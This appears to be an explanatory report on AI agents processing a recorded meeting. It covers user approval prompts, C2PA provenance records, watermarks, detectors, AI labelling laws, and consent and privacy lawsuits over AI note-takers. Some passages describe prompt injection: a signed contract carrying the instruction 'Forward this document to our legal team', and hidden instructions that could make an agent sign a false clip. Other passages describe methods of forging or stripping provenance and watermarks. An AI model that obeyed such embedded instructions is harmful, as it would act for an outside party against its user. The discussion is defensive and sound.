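In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the clearest prompt took a median of 33 seconds. At that rate, 200 prompts would take almost two hours, and most people would stop reading them long before the end. A single prompt before the agent sends out the meeting minutes would take only about 30 seconds. Sandboxes and automatic checks make it practical to ask the user only at such steps.

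Sending the minutes is a good candidate for approval because the user knows things that the software doesn't. The supplier may be on the mailing list by mistake or because the team agreed to share the minutes, and the software can't determine which from the address alone. Salerno and colleagues also recommend telling users whether an action can be undone, so that they know when to take more care.

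People may not be more careful when prompts are rare, though. Neither experiment tested whether someone who gets one prompt a week judges it better than someone who gets 18 in a few minutes. When harmful requests are also rare, people may approve from habit. If the possible damage is very large, it is safer to withhold the permission altogether than to ask the user.

Approval is still useful as a second check. Suppose an automatic check misses 17% of unwanted actions, as auto mode does, and the user wrongly approves 40% of those it misses. If the two kinds of mistake were unrelated, about 7% of unwanted actions would get past both. The true figure is probably higher, because an action that looks reasonable to the automatic check will often look reasonable to the user too.

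## Can an agent tell where a file came from and whether it was altered?

A user who reads the minutes before approving the email still relies on the recording and the contract they were based on. An agent's software can sometimes tell which device or program signed a file and whether anyone changed it afterwards, but only if the file was signed and the signed record is still attached. These checks can't show that what people say in the recording is true.

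Evidence of a file's provenance, meaning its origin and history, comes mainly from signed records, watermarks and stored fingerprints. If a file has none of these, statistical detectors can look for traces of AI generation, but they make far more mistakes.

### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials are signed provenance records attached to media under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. C2PA's explainer outlines the current version, 2.4. The details below come from the full text of version 2.3, which C2PA (2026) published in January. A camera or editing program creates a record in six steps:

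1. It writes statements about the file, called assertions. These can cover the device, the time and place of recording, each edit, and any use of AI.
2. It computes a hash of the file, a short number that changes if anyone alters the data. The hash skips the space reserved for the record itself, which isn't finished yet.
3. It lists the statements in a "claim", with a hash of each one. One of the statements contains the hash of the file.
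4. It signs the claim with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it.
5. It attaches a certificate, in which a certification authority confirms whose key it is. It can also add a timestamp from an outside service.
6. It packs everything into a unit called a manifest and usually embeds this in the file.

If someone later edits a statement, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If they also edit the claim to match, the signature check fails.

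A checker reports one of three states for a record. A record is "well-formed" if it follows the format. It is "valid" if the signature also matches, the certificate was in date, and no revocation check has rejected the certificate. It is "trusted" if the certificate also leads back to an authority on a list the checker accepts. Separately, the checker recomputes the file's hash to find out whether the protected parts have changed.

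A valid record is not necessarily a trusted one, because anyone can make their own certificate and use it to produce a valid record. C2PA keeps an official trust list of certificate authorities, and according to its FAQ, these authorities issue certificates only to products that its conformance programme has approved. The signer is therefore usually a product. The core standard doesn't cover people's identities, though extensions do, so a record might identify a camera without naming the colleague who held it.

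### One video from the camera to the minutes

Suppose a colleague films the meeting room during the call with a camera that signs its recordings. The user cuts ten minutes of small talk from the video and gives the rest to the agent, which makes a short clip to go with the minutes. If every program supports the standard, the record grows like this:

| Step | What the software signs | What a checker can confirm afterwards |
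|---|---|---|
| The camera saves 50 minutes of video | The device, the time and a hash of the file | The file hasn't changed since the camera signed it |
| An editing program cuts ten minutes | The cut, the original as a source file, and a new hash | The shorter file hasn't changed since the edit, and the camera's record passed when the program opened it |
| The agent makes a two-minute clip | The cut, the use of AI, the 40-minute video as a source, and a new hash | The clip hasn't changed since the agent's software signed it |
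| A chat service compresses the clip | Nothing | The hash no longer matches, or the record is gone |

The checker can't test the camera's hash against the shorter video, because that hash covers ten minutes that have been cut. The editing program has to test the original when opening it and store the result in the new record. Anyone who checks the shorter video later is relying on that program to have run the test and recorded the true result.

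If the user cuts the video in a program that doesn't support the standard, that edit is missing from the history. According to C2PA, when a supporting program next signs the file, its signature counts as an implicit endorsement of the unrecorded edit. The user would need to know how far to trust the program that signed the file.

Signing also creates a risk, because a hidden instruction could get the agent to sign a false clip in the company's name. Like other credentials, the signing key should stay outside the sandbox, and the service that holds the key should limit what it signs.

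The minutes can have a C2PA record too. These records already worked in PDFs, and C2PA announced that version 2.3 adds support for plain text documents. If a colleague copies one paragraph into an email, the record usually won't be copied with it.

### What a valid signature shows

People often take a provenance badge as a general sign that a file is reliable. It can answer the first two of these questions, but not the third:

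- **Who signed the file?** The certificate answers this, if the checker trusts the authority that issued it and nobody has stolen or misused the key.
- **Has the file changed since then?** The hash answers this for the parts it covers.
- **Is the content true?** The record can't establish this. If someone points a signing camera at a screen showing a fake video, the camera produces a perfectly good signature. It does the same when a supplier lies about a delivery date on a genuine call.

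*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of evidence about synthetic images and video, adds that a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. If the user stopped the camera before the supplier corrected a price, the video could pass every check and still mislead the team.

The hash also covers data that the user can't see. If the supplier signs a PDF that contains an invisible ten-day payment term, the signature is valid for the hidden line too. The signature is useful evidence that the line was there when the supplier signed, but the user gets no warning about it.

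A valid signature on a file does not give the file's instructions any authority over the agent. Suppose the user asks only for meeting minutes, and the supplier's signed contract includes the sentence "Forward this document to our legal team". The signature helps establish who wrote that sentence, but the user did not ask the agent to forward anything. Software can record the signer as the source on a data label, but should still treat the contract as untrusted when deciding what to do.

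### Where signed records have failed

The most detailed criticism is *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and researchers from the US National Security Agency and the company Hacker Factor. They examined versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the C2PA specification and products that use it, and found that these don't reliably achieve even C2PA's own two security goals of detecting changes to the record and to the protected parts of the file.

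A photographer showed how to get a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checker still reported the signature as valid, while another approved checker reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The specification makes revocation checks optional because looking up a certificate can reveal what someone is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that the checks should be compulsory and that a downloaded list of revoked certificates would protect privacy better.

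They also changed the location stored in a photo from a Pixel 10 Pro, and an approved checker displayed the false location without a warning. The phone had left the location out of the hash so that users could remove it later for privacy. In another test they replaced a timestamp, and the signature still passed because the signed data contains no reference to the timestamp.

A file's record can also start failing checks when nobody has altered the file. An image from a pilot scheme by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. Under C2PA's specification, however, a camera's record stays valid indefinitely, and a trusted timestamp lets checkers confirm that the certificate was valid on the day of signing. A company that must keep a signed contract for several years shouldn't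 assume that its record will still pass.

C2PA froze its interim trust list on 1 January 2026 in favour of the official one, so a checker that accepts only the official list may not trust an older record.

Sources also disagree about what product approval means. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* says the conformance programme validates that a product creates, signs and reads records correctly. Golaszewski and colleagues say approval rests largely on what companies report about themselves, and that nobody examines the source code or how the product works. Approved checkers gave the two contradictory results for the Nikon image, which supports their criticism.

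These examples show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Google adopted some of the team's suggestions and version 2.3 included some, but version 2.4 addressed none of the remaining concerns. The team considers Content Credentials promising but not ready for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence.

Researchers at Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, are more optimistic. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) think that software can verify a file's history with high confidence if a secure online service signs the record and a watermark links the file to it. But they agree that ordinary offline devices can't provide that level of confidence. The owner of a PC can usually replace or modify any program on it, including the one that signs, though phones protect the signing program better. A call that the user records on a laptop is therefore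 weaker evidence than one that the meeting provider signs on its own servers, even if a checker shows the same badge for both.

### Watermarks such as SynthID

A watermark is a signal in the picture or sound itself, so it can survive conversions that remove an attached record. An encoder makes changes too small for people to notice, and a matching decoder looks for the pattern. Google's SynthID is one of the most widely used watermarking systems. In its image version, a trained network adds the signal after an image model has produced the picture, while some other methods add it during generation.

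In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) tested a similar system, Meta's Pixel Seal, which puts 256 bits into each image. They counted the watermark as present if the decoder recovered at least about three-quarters of the bits. An unmarked image should match about half of them by chance. If the bits decoded from it are as random as coin tosses, the chance of matching at least three-quarters is less than one in a trillion.

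In one study, researchers watermarked 500 generated images, then compressed them, cropped them, or simulated the damage from sharing a screenshot online. Their combined check of watermarks and signed records classified every image correctly, so the watermark survived all three kinds of edit. They tested only one generator and one watermark, and nobody tried to remove the watermark.

People who try to remove a watermark often succeed. The winner of a 2024 competition removed several kinds of image watermark almost completely, with little loss of quality, and other researchers have had similar results with audio. Attackers have also copied watermarks onto genuine images to make them look AI-generated. Text is even harder to watermark, because paraphrasing can remove the signal and short passages contain too little of it. For example, a colleague's edits to meeting minutes might remove the watermark.

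Many generators don't add a usable mark. A survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues, which Nemecek and colleagues cite, found adequate watermarking in only 38% of AI image generators and C2PA-style labels in 18%. The survey predates the labelling duties that took effect in 2026, so the shares may be higher now. A SynthID check can find Google's watermark, but it can't rule out that a file came from another company's model or from an open model run without a watermark.

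Watermarks and signed records can also contradict each other. Nemecek and colleagues took watermarked AI images and signed them with records that described an edit in a photo program but left out the AI origin, an omission the specification allows. Both the records and the watermarks passed their checks. A program that read only the record would have found no sign that the image was AI-generated.

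Nemecek and colleagues signed the images with a certificate they had made themselves, so a checker that requires a trusted signer would have rejected them. The Nikon case suggests that requiring a trusted signer isn't enough protection, because the signature in that case came from a real camera with a genuine certificate. Comparing the two signals takes little work, but Nemecek and colleagues knew of no product that did it.

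### Fingerprints of known files

A fingerprint is a number that software computes from a file and looks up in a database, without anyone having to add anything to the file. An exact fingerprint matches only identical copies, while a perceptual fingerprint also matches near copies, such as compressed versions, because software computes it from a simplified version of the picture or sound.

Perceptual fingerprints sometimes match unrelated files, and attackers can create such matches deliberately. Young and colleagues don't consider the method reliable enough for high-confidence results, and recommend that a person review each match. The method also can't recognise anything that isn't in the database, and a private call usually won't be.

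An exact fingerprint, or hash, is useful for such a call if someone saves it early. The meeting organiser could compute the recording's hash when the call ends and post it where participants can read it but not change it. The agent's software could then compute the hash of its own copy and compare the two. Matching hashes would show that the copies are identical, but a mismatch would show only that something differs, perhaps because somebody saved the video in another format.

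Watermarks and fingerprints can also help software recover a file's signed record if it has been lost. The software looks up the fingerprint, or a reference number contained in the watermark, in a database that returns the record. C2PA calls this a soft binding. It works only if the database is still running and the agent's network rules allow it to connect.

### Detectors when fakes are rare

A detector is a trained model that looks for statistical traces of AI generation. It doesn't depend on the file's maker, so its result is sometimes the only technical evidence about a fake from an open model. Young and colleagues speculate, based on analyses by Microsoft's team, that Microsoft's image and video detectors might be about 95% accurate, assuming the detector was trained on the generator's output and nobody is trying to fool it.

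On difficult test sets in a 2025 study, less than 70% of the images that off-the-shelf detectors flagged as AI-generated really were. In other research, deliberate attacks cut the share of fakes that some detectors caught to below 70%, and in some cases below 30%. Generators have improved since these studies. Fake audio is particularly hard to detect because voices, languages, accents and recording quality vary so much.

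As with filters for hidden instructions, most alarms are false when fakes are rare, even at 95% accuracy. Suppose a company's agents process 10,000 recordings a year, and a detector catches 95% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine files. If *p* is the share of fakes, the share of flagged files that are genuine is:

0.05(1 − *p*) ÷ [0.05(1 − *p*) + 0.95*p*]

| Share of recordings that are fake | Fakes flagged | Genuine files flagged | Flagged files that are genuine |
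|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,750 | 250 | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 or 10 | About 500 | 98% |

If 1% of recordings are fake, a flagged recording has a 16% chance of being fake. That is enough to justify a closer look, but not to accuse a colleague. An unflagged recording has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being fake, mostly because fakes are rare to begin with.

If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, a recording that both flagged would have a 78% chance of being fake. But detectors are often trained on similar examples and make similar mistakes. Phoning a participant to ask whether they agreed to the price is likely to be more informative than using another detector.

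It is also becoming less clear what counts as a fake. Meeting programs blur backgrounds and clean up voices, sometimes with AI, so a detector may flag a call in which every word is genuine. Young and colleagues expect such cosmetic changes to be hard to tell apart from ones that alter the meaning. A dishonest participant could exploit this confusion to dismiss a real recording as AI-generated.

### What an agent does with these records

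An agent's model usually doesn't receive a file's provenance record, because converting the file for the model leaves out the part that contains the record. Unless the developer runs a checker on the original upload and gives the model the result, the model can only guess from the content where the file came from and whether it was altered.

Developers have made more progress with media that their assistants generate. OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to images from ChatGPT in 2024, and Google adds SynthID to images from Gemini. In November 2025, Google added a check to the Gemini app that lets a user upload a picture and ask whether Google's AI made it. These measures don't guarantee that an agent will keep a camera's provenance record when it trims someone's video. A user can test this by giving the agent a copy of a signed file, asking for a small edit, and running both versions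 through a provenance checker.

An agent that can run code could run the checker itself, since C2PA tools are open source. Having ordinary software run it before the model reads anything is safer, for three reasons. The checker is one more program that decodes possibly hostile files, so it needs its own sandbox. Checking whether a certificate has been revoked requires a network connection, which the agent's workspace may not have. The record can also contain free text, where an attacker could hide instructions to the model. The software should pass the model only fixed results, such as "valid" or "no record", and the signer's name if it matches one on the software's own list.

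For the minutes, sensible responses to the results might be:

| Result | Possible explanation | What the agent's software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted record and matching hash | A known product signed the file, and the protected parts are unchanged | Name the signer next to the source |
| Valid record from an unknown signer | Someone made their own certificate | Treat the file as unsigned |
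| Hash doesn't match | Tampering or an ordinary conversion | Ask the sender for the original |
| No record | Nobody added one, or a conversion removed it | Confirm important figures another way |
| Record and watermark disagree | Someone left out the AI origin or forged the watermark | Show the conflict to the user |

An agent can infer little from a missing provenance record. C2PA itself answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials. If an agent refused every unsigned file, users would soon turn the check off.

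### Labelling duties in December 2026

The EU, California and China all require companies to label some AI-generated media. The main duties under these rules apply to providers of the systems that generate the media, so the rules help identify artificial content but do little to authenticate real recordings.

| Rules | Main duty | Media covered | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Mark output so that software can detect it as AI-generated or manipulated | Sound, images, video and text | New systems since 2 August 2026, older ones since 2 December 2026 |
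| California AI Transparency Act | Add a hidden label, offer a visible one, and provide a free detection tool | Images, video and sound | 2 August 2026 |
| China's labelling measures | Add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata | Text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes | 1 September 2025 |

The EU has two dates because its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems already on the market before 2 August got four extra months. That period ended on 2 December, so the duty now covers both those systems and newer ones. The European Commission has published guidelines, and a voluntary code of practice on marking exists, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

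Article 50(2) exempts AI that only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the user's material or its meaning. Trimming silence from the recording would probably qualify. Minutes are harder to classify because they are new text meant to preserve the meaning of the call. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* warns that an exemption that seems to apply under the Act may turn out to be narrower under the Commission's guidelines.

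California's disclosure rules apply to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The hidden label should, as far as feasible, give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation or alteration, and a unique identifier (Mayer Brown, 2025). The rules don't cover written minutes, but they could cover an AI-generated audio summary of the meeting.

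From January 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) requires large online platforms to look for provenance data in the content they distribute, show it to users, and keep it where technically feasible. This should mean fewer records are lost on upload. From 2028, makers of new cameras and recorders must offer buyers the option of adding provenance data. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports that lawmakers were already considering changes to several current requirements, so companies should check the latest text.

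China's earlier rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated and AI-edited media, forbid anyone to delete, alter or hide the required labels. The 2025 measures also require platforms to look for the hidden label and tell users whether content is confirmed, possible or suspected AI output.

California requires labels that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible. Young and colleagues object that current technology can't achieve this, since novices can remove visible marks and skilled attackers can remove hidden ones. They also worry that platforms will present unsigned metadata as reliable, even though anyone can edit it. Even a correct label on a cloned voice shows only that AI produced the sound, not whether the speaker agreed to the cloning.

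## Who must agree before an agent reads, keeps or reuses a recording?

Someone who agrees to a recorded meeting hasn't necessarily agreed to let an AI company process their voice, keep the file for years or train a model on it. The user who uploads the recording can agree to all this for themselves, but usually not for the other people on the call. There are four separate permissions:

| Permission | What it allows | In the example |
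|---|---|---|
| To record | Capturing what people say and show | The meeting program saves the 40-minute call |
| To analyse | Having an agent process the recording | The agent transcribes the call and writes minutes |
| To keep or train | Letting the provider store the file after the task, or improve its models with it | The call becomes training data |
| To copy | Making new speech or video in someone's voice or likeness | The agent reads the minutes aloud in the manager's voice |

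The law sometimes allows one of these steps without the person's agreement. But permission for one step doesn't automatically extend to the others.

### Why the user can't agree for everyone

A user who opens an account accepts the provider's terms, which are a contract between the user and the provider. The other people on a recorded call are not parties to that contract and may never have heard of the provider.

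Providers often make the user responsible for getting everyone else's permission. According to the complaint in *Brewer v. Otter.ai, Inc* (2025), the note-taking company Otter asks account holders to "make sure" they have the necessary permissions from co-workers, friends and others. The user may not know what the provider does with the data, and the provider may never find out whether the user asked for permission. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) suggests that a company whose product depends on other people's consent should get that consent itself or block use of the product without it.

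A note-taker that joins a live call can post a message to everyone on it, but an agent that receives an uploaded recording a week later has no way to reach them. It can only ask the user to say who was on the call and what they were told.

### US rules on recording

U.S. federal law requires only one party's consent. *Title 18, Section 2511* (2023) lets a private person intercept a call if they are on it or if one participant has agreed beforehand, unless they do so in order to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as invading a person's privacy).

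About a dozen states go further and require everyone's consent. California Penal Code *Section 632* (2024) makes it a crime to record a confidential communication without the consent of all parties. A conversation isn't confidential if the people in it should reasonably expect someone to record it. If the person recording clearly announces it at the start of a call, anyone who stays has arguably consented, and the call may no longer count as confidential.

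California Penal Code's *Section 632.7* (2023) requires everyone's consent to record a call involving a mobile or cordless phone, whether or not the call is confidential. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, California's Supreme Court has ruled that this applies to people on the call as well as outsiders. The section lists only kinds of telephone, so it probably doesn't cover a video call between laptops, but it could if a colleague dials in from a mobile.

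Calls often cross state lines. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied the state's all-party rule to calls that a company recorded in Georgia, where one party's consent is enough. A user who doesn't know where everyone on a call is should follow the all-party rule.

These laws mainly cover capturing a conversation, so they apply more directly to a live note-taker than to an agent that receives a finished file. Uploading a lawfully made recording mostly raises questions of privacy, confidentiality and biometric data. If the recording was unlawful, the upload can be a further offence, because federal law also forbids using or disclosing the contents of a call while knowing it was illegally intercepted.

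### When a voice becomes a voiceprint

A voiceprint is a set of measurements of a person's voice that software can use to recognise them. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 regulates voiceprints, fingerprints and scans of the face, hand or eye. Before a company collects any of this data, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a policy for destroying the data once it has served its purpose, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

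People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since 2024, repeated collection from the same person by the same method counts as one violation, and an electronic signature is enough for the release. A class of 5,000 people with one negligent violation each could still claim $5 million. According to Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class Comprised Of Customers* (2026), an Illinois court has certified a class of Siri users against Apple, and the class will probably include millions of people.

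An ordinary recording isn't a voiceprint, but courts haven't settled when it becomes one. In June 2026 a federal judge let a case against Meta over Facebook and Messenger audio continue. Meta denied ever using the plaintiff's recordings to identify her, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*. The judge held that BIPA applies if Meta *could* have done so, and found enough evidence of that ability to justify a trial. She declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

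An agent writing minutes might separate the voices in one file and label them "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2" without identifying them. If it names the speakers by comparing their voices with samples from earlier meetings, it comes much closer to what Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) regulates. A company can avoid the comparison if its meeting program records each participant on a separate channel, because each channel is already linked to a logged-in participant.

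### European data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all four steps. A recording of identifiable people is personal data, and anyone who uses it needs one of six lawful bases, such as consent, performing a contract, meeting a legal obligation or "legitimate interests". To rely on legitimate interests, a company must need the data for a genuine purpose and weigh that purpose against the interests of the people recorded. A company might justify minutes of a routine supplier call this way, provided it tells everyone on the call.

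Consent requires a clear, voluntary act, so silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count. European regulators doubt that employees can usually consent freely to something their employer wants, so a company may have a stronger legal basis if it relies on legitimate interests and gives clear notice than if it makes everyone sign a consent form. National law can be stricter. Germany, for example, makes it a crime to record someone's private speech without permission.

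The GDPR doesn't apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". Someone who asks an agent to summarise a family discussion is probably exempt, but someone who uses one to write minutes for work isn't. The EU's top court interpreted the exemption narrowly in 2014, ruling that it didn't cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. The exemption also doesn't cover the company that supplies the agent.

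EU law gives biometric data extra protection when someone processes it to identify a specific person, and explicit consent is the usual way to make that processing lawful. This rule depends on the purpose of the processing, whereas the judge in the Meta case asked what the company was able to do. A tool that could identify speakers but isn't used to do so may therefore raise a biometric problem in Illinois but not in the EU.

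Under the GDPR, a provider that only follows its customer's instructions is a "processor". If it decides to train its own models on a recorded call, it becomes a "controller" for that use and needs its own lawful basis. European regulators said in December 2024 that legitimate interests can sometimes serve as that basis. The European Commission proposed changes to several GDPR rules in November 2025, so companies should check the text in force.

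### The lawsuits over AI note-takers

US courts are working out whether a note-taking service is more like a participant's own recording device or an outside company that listens in. California's wiretap law treats the two differently.

Justin Brewer sued Otter in August 2025. He had no Otter account, but another participant used its note-taker on a Zoom call he joined that February. His complaint alleges that Otter asks only the host for consent, and asks no one if the host has linked an Otter account to the meeting program. Otter could email participants a notice before the meeting, but that setting was off by default. The complaint quotes Otter's privacy policy as allowing the company to train its models on "de-identified" audio and on transcripts that might contain personal information.

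A judge combined four such suits in October 2025. In the combined complaint, the plaintiffs also allege that Otter took screenshots and used voiceprints to recognise speakers across meetings. Otter replied that it only provides a service to the account holder or host, so it can't be an eavesdropper.

On 13 August 2026 Judge Eumi K. Lee allowed the main claims against Otter.ai under the federal and California wiretap laws and BIPA to proceed. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that Otter's alleged use of conversations for its own purposes made it plausible that the company was a third-party eavesdropper. Lee dismissed the computer-hacking claims and some of the privacy claims, but MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs may amend them. O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker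 Just Became A Liability* reports that a general invasion-of-privacy claim survived only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider, since calling a conversation "sensitive" wasn't enough.

At this stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and considers whether they would amount to a violation, so Lee did not decide whether Otter broke the law. Otter can still dispute the allegations or show that people consented.

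The federal claim may be the weakest, because the account holder's consent would normally defeat it. The plaintiffs rely on the exception for interceptions with a criminal or tortious purpose. A day before the ruling, Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) noted that the federal appeals court for the region requires a wrongful purpose other than the interception itself. O'Connell reports that Lee found the plaintiffs' theory plausible.

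Several other cases test different facts:

| Case | What the plaintiff alleges | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|
| *Chamberlain v. Granola* | The software transcribes calls from the user's own computer, with no visible sign to others | Filed in July 2026 |
| *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI* | A note-taker made voiceprints without written consent | Filed in December 2025 |
| *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* | An AI agent answered a restaurant's phone and kept the call to improve its models | Filed in July 2026 |
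| *Thele v. Google* | Google switched on Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default | Dismissed in July 2026, then amended |

*The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) reports that Granola advertised that "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Granola offers a chat message and a video watermark to alert participants, but both are off by default. The company says it doesn't save audio. This may not help much in California, because the state's law, as O'Connell points out, also covers learning what people say, which a live transcript makes possible.

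In *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI Corp* (2025), a woman attended an Illinois organisation's online meeting, where a participant had switched on Fireflies through the organisation's account. The complaint argues that the software must have measured her voice to attribute statements to her. The software's speaker-recognition feature supports that argument, but Fireflies could still show that it tells speakers apart without creating a voiceprint.

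The Gemini case failed at first because the plaintiffs didn't show concrete harm. They claimed that Gemini could have read sensitive messages, but they didn't identify any data it had actually accessed, according to Wen, a lawyer writing on the blog Inside Class Actions. *Ambriz v. Google* addressed a different question, whether a voice product can count as a third party under California's wiretap law. The judge ruled that it can if its maker has the "capability" to use the data for its own benefit (Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025)). Even if capability is enough to make a company a third party, a plaintiff in federal court must also show concrete harm.

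Some companies have won disputes over training. In a case against Heartland Dental, a court found that refining an AI with call data was "at minimum incidental" to providing the phone service, according to Cahoy, a defence lawyer. The court applied a federal exception for the ordinary course of business, so the ruling doesn't settle how California's law treats the same conduct, but it shows that judges disagree about whether improving a model is part of the service or a separate use.

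### Is notice enough?

One argument that notice is enough is that callers have heard "this call may be recorded" for decades and can hang up if they object. In *Kearney*, California's Supreme Court said that a business doesn't violate the all-party rule if it tells everyone at the start of a call that it will record it. Collecting signatures before every call would be tedious, and people would probably sign without reading, much as they approve an agent's actions out of habit.

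Telling people that a meeting is being recorded protects them less when they can't realistically leave, as in a meeting with their manager. Latecomers may also miss the notice. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes a US case in which an AI note-taker recorded and circulated allegedly discriminatory remarks that people made after a participant had left. The speakers might have known about the note-taker at the start and forgotten about it by then.

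A notice may also omit the use of a recording that people would object to. The plaintiff in the SoundHound case heard that her call "will be recorded". She argues that the notice did not mention that an outside AI company would receive the call and use it for its own purposes (Bleicher and Landis, 2026, *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*). If a court agrees, the standard announcement in a meeting program could cover recording the user's call but not what an agent's provider does with it later.

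Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* advises disclosing the tool and getting affirmative consent from everyone until the courts settle the matter. This is the safest course for a company worried about being sued. For ordinary minutes of a work call, a specific notice and a real chance to object seem enough to protect people, at least where the law allows recording on that basis. Training on the call should require separate consent because it mainly benefits the provider and may be impossible to reverse. Illinois already requires a written release for voiceprints.

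In the example, a useful notice would tell everyone that the meeting program is recording and that an AI agent will write the minutes. It would also say which company runs the agent, how long that company keeps the recording, whether it trains on the recording, and who to contact with an objection.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep

The main difference is between personal and business accounts. The table summarises terms that the three companies published in late 2025. They revise these terms often, so a user should check the account's settings before uploading a recording.

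| Account | Used for training? | Storage, deletion and human review |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Yes, unless the user opts out | Kept until the user deletes the chat, then normally removed within 30 days; authorised staff may review some chats |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API | Not by default | Enterprise administrators set the period; the API normally keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse |
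| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Only if the user's setting allows it | Up to five years if the user allows training; deleted chats normally removed within 30 days; chats flagged for breaking the rules kept for up to two years |
| Claude Team, Enterprise and API | Not by default | Depends on the contract and the organisation's settings |
| Gemini app, personal | Yes, if the user saves activity | 18 months by default; chats that human reviewers have seen kept for up to three years; 72 hours if saving is off |
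| Gemini in Google Workspace | Not without the customer's permission | Administrators set the period |
| Gemini API | Yes on the free service, no on the paid one | Human reviewers may read data from the free service |

Anthropic doesn't train Claude on conversation data from Team and Enterprise accounts, according to its current guide to Claude Cowork. It also keeps the servers for Cowork's cloud sessions separate from those it uses for training. OpenAI users can choose in their data settings whether OpenAI can train on their data, and Lockdown Mode doesn't change that choice.

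An employee who uploads a team call to a personal account for convenience may therefore let the provider train on a recording that otherwise would not have been used for training. The other people on the call can't opt out, because the setting belongs to the account holder. When a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI and Anthropic may also keep the whole conversation and learn from it, even if the user has opted out of training.

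Human review has a similar weakness. The complaint against Otter quotes a policy of getting "explicit permission" before staff listen to particular recordings. The user gives that permission by ticking a box when rating the transcript, so a reviewer can hear a colleague's voice without that colleague's permission.

### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting an uploaded recording may leave the transcript in the chat, and it doesn't remove what is in the agent's memory or the recipients' inboxes. If the agent saved the minutes through a connector, the cloud service also has a copy under its own retention rules.

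Disconnecting a service doesn't delete what it has already collected. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns that when a company's administrator revokes Otter's access, the data Otter has already captured stays on its systems. The company has to ask Otter separately to delete it. The firm also says that once a user grants access with a single click, Otter can join every meeting in the user's calendar, including ones the user declined.

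Deleting a recording also can't remove its data from a model already trained on it. Granola acknowledges this, and says it "cannot guarantee that anonymized data wasn't used" before a user opted out. Opting out later protects only future calls, so the setting needs to be right before the first upload.

A court order can prevent a provider from deleting a user's data. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others. The order covered personal accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise, and OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended that September. During those months, if a user deleted a recording's transcript from a personal account, OpenAI still had to keep it.

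### Notices, redaction and refusals

Software can enforce some of these permissions, although each method covers only part of the problem.

Live notices work best when participants can act on them. Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* explains that some note-takers let only the host or subscriber control the tool, while others let anyone pause or stop it. The complaint against Otter cites a rival, Read.ai, that lets any participant stop the recording, even without an account. This gives people a choice, though a junior employee may not want to stop a manager's note-taker.

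Users can redact a file before uploading it to the agent's provider. Software on their own computer can cut part of a recording, blur a face or replace names in a transcript. Redacting after the upload hides details only from people who read the meeting's minutes, because the provider already has the original. Even after good redaction, colleagues may recognise "Participant 3" as the only person who works in shipping.

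De-identified data carries a similar risk when a provider trains on it. The complaint against Otter cites Sarkar and colleagues (2024), who trained a classifier on de-identified clinical notes and then tried to work out which notes had been in its training data. They called the attack "quite successful". Their test didn't involve speech or a large language model, so it is weak evidence of how often an attack on Otter's models would work. But removing names doesn't guarantee that nobody can trace the data.

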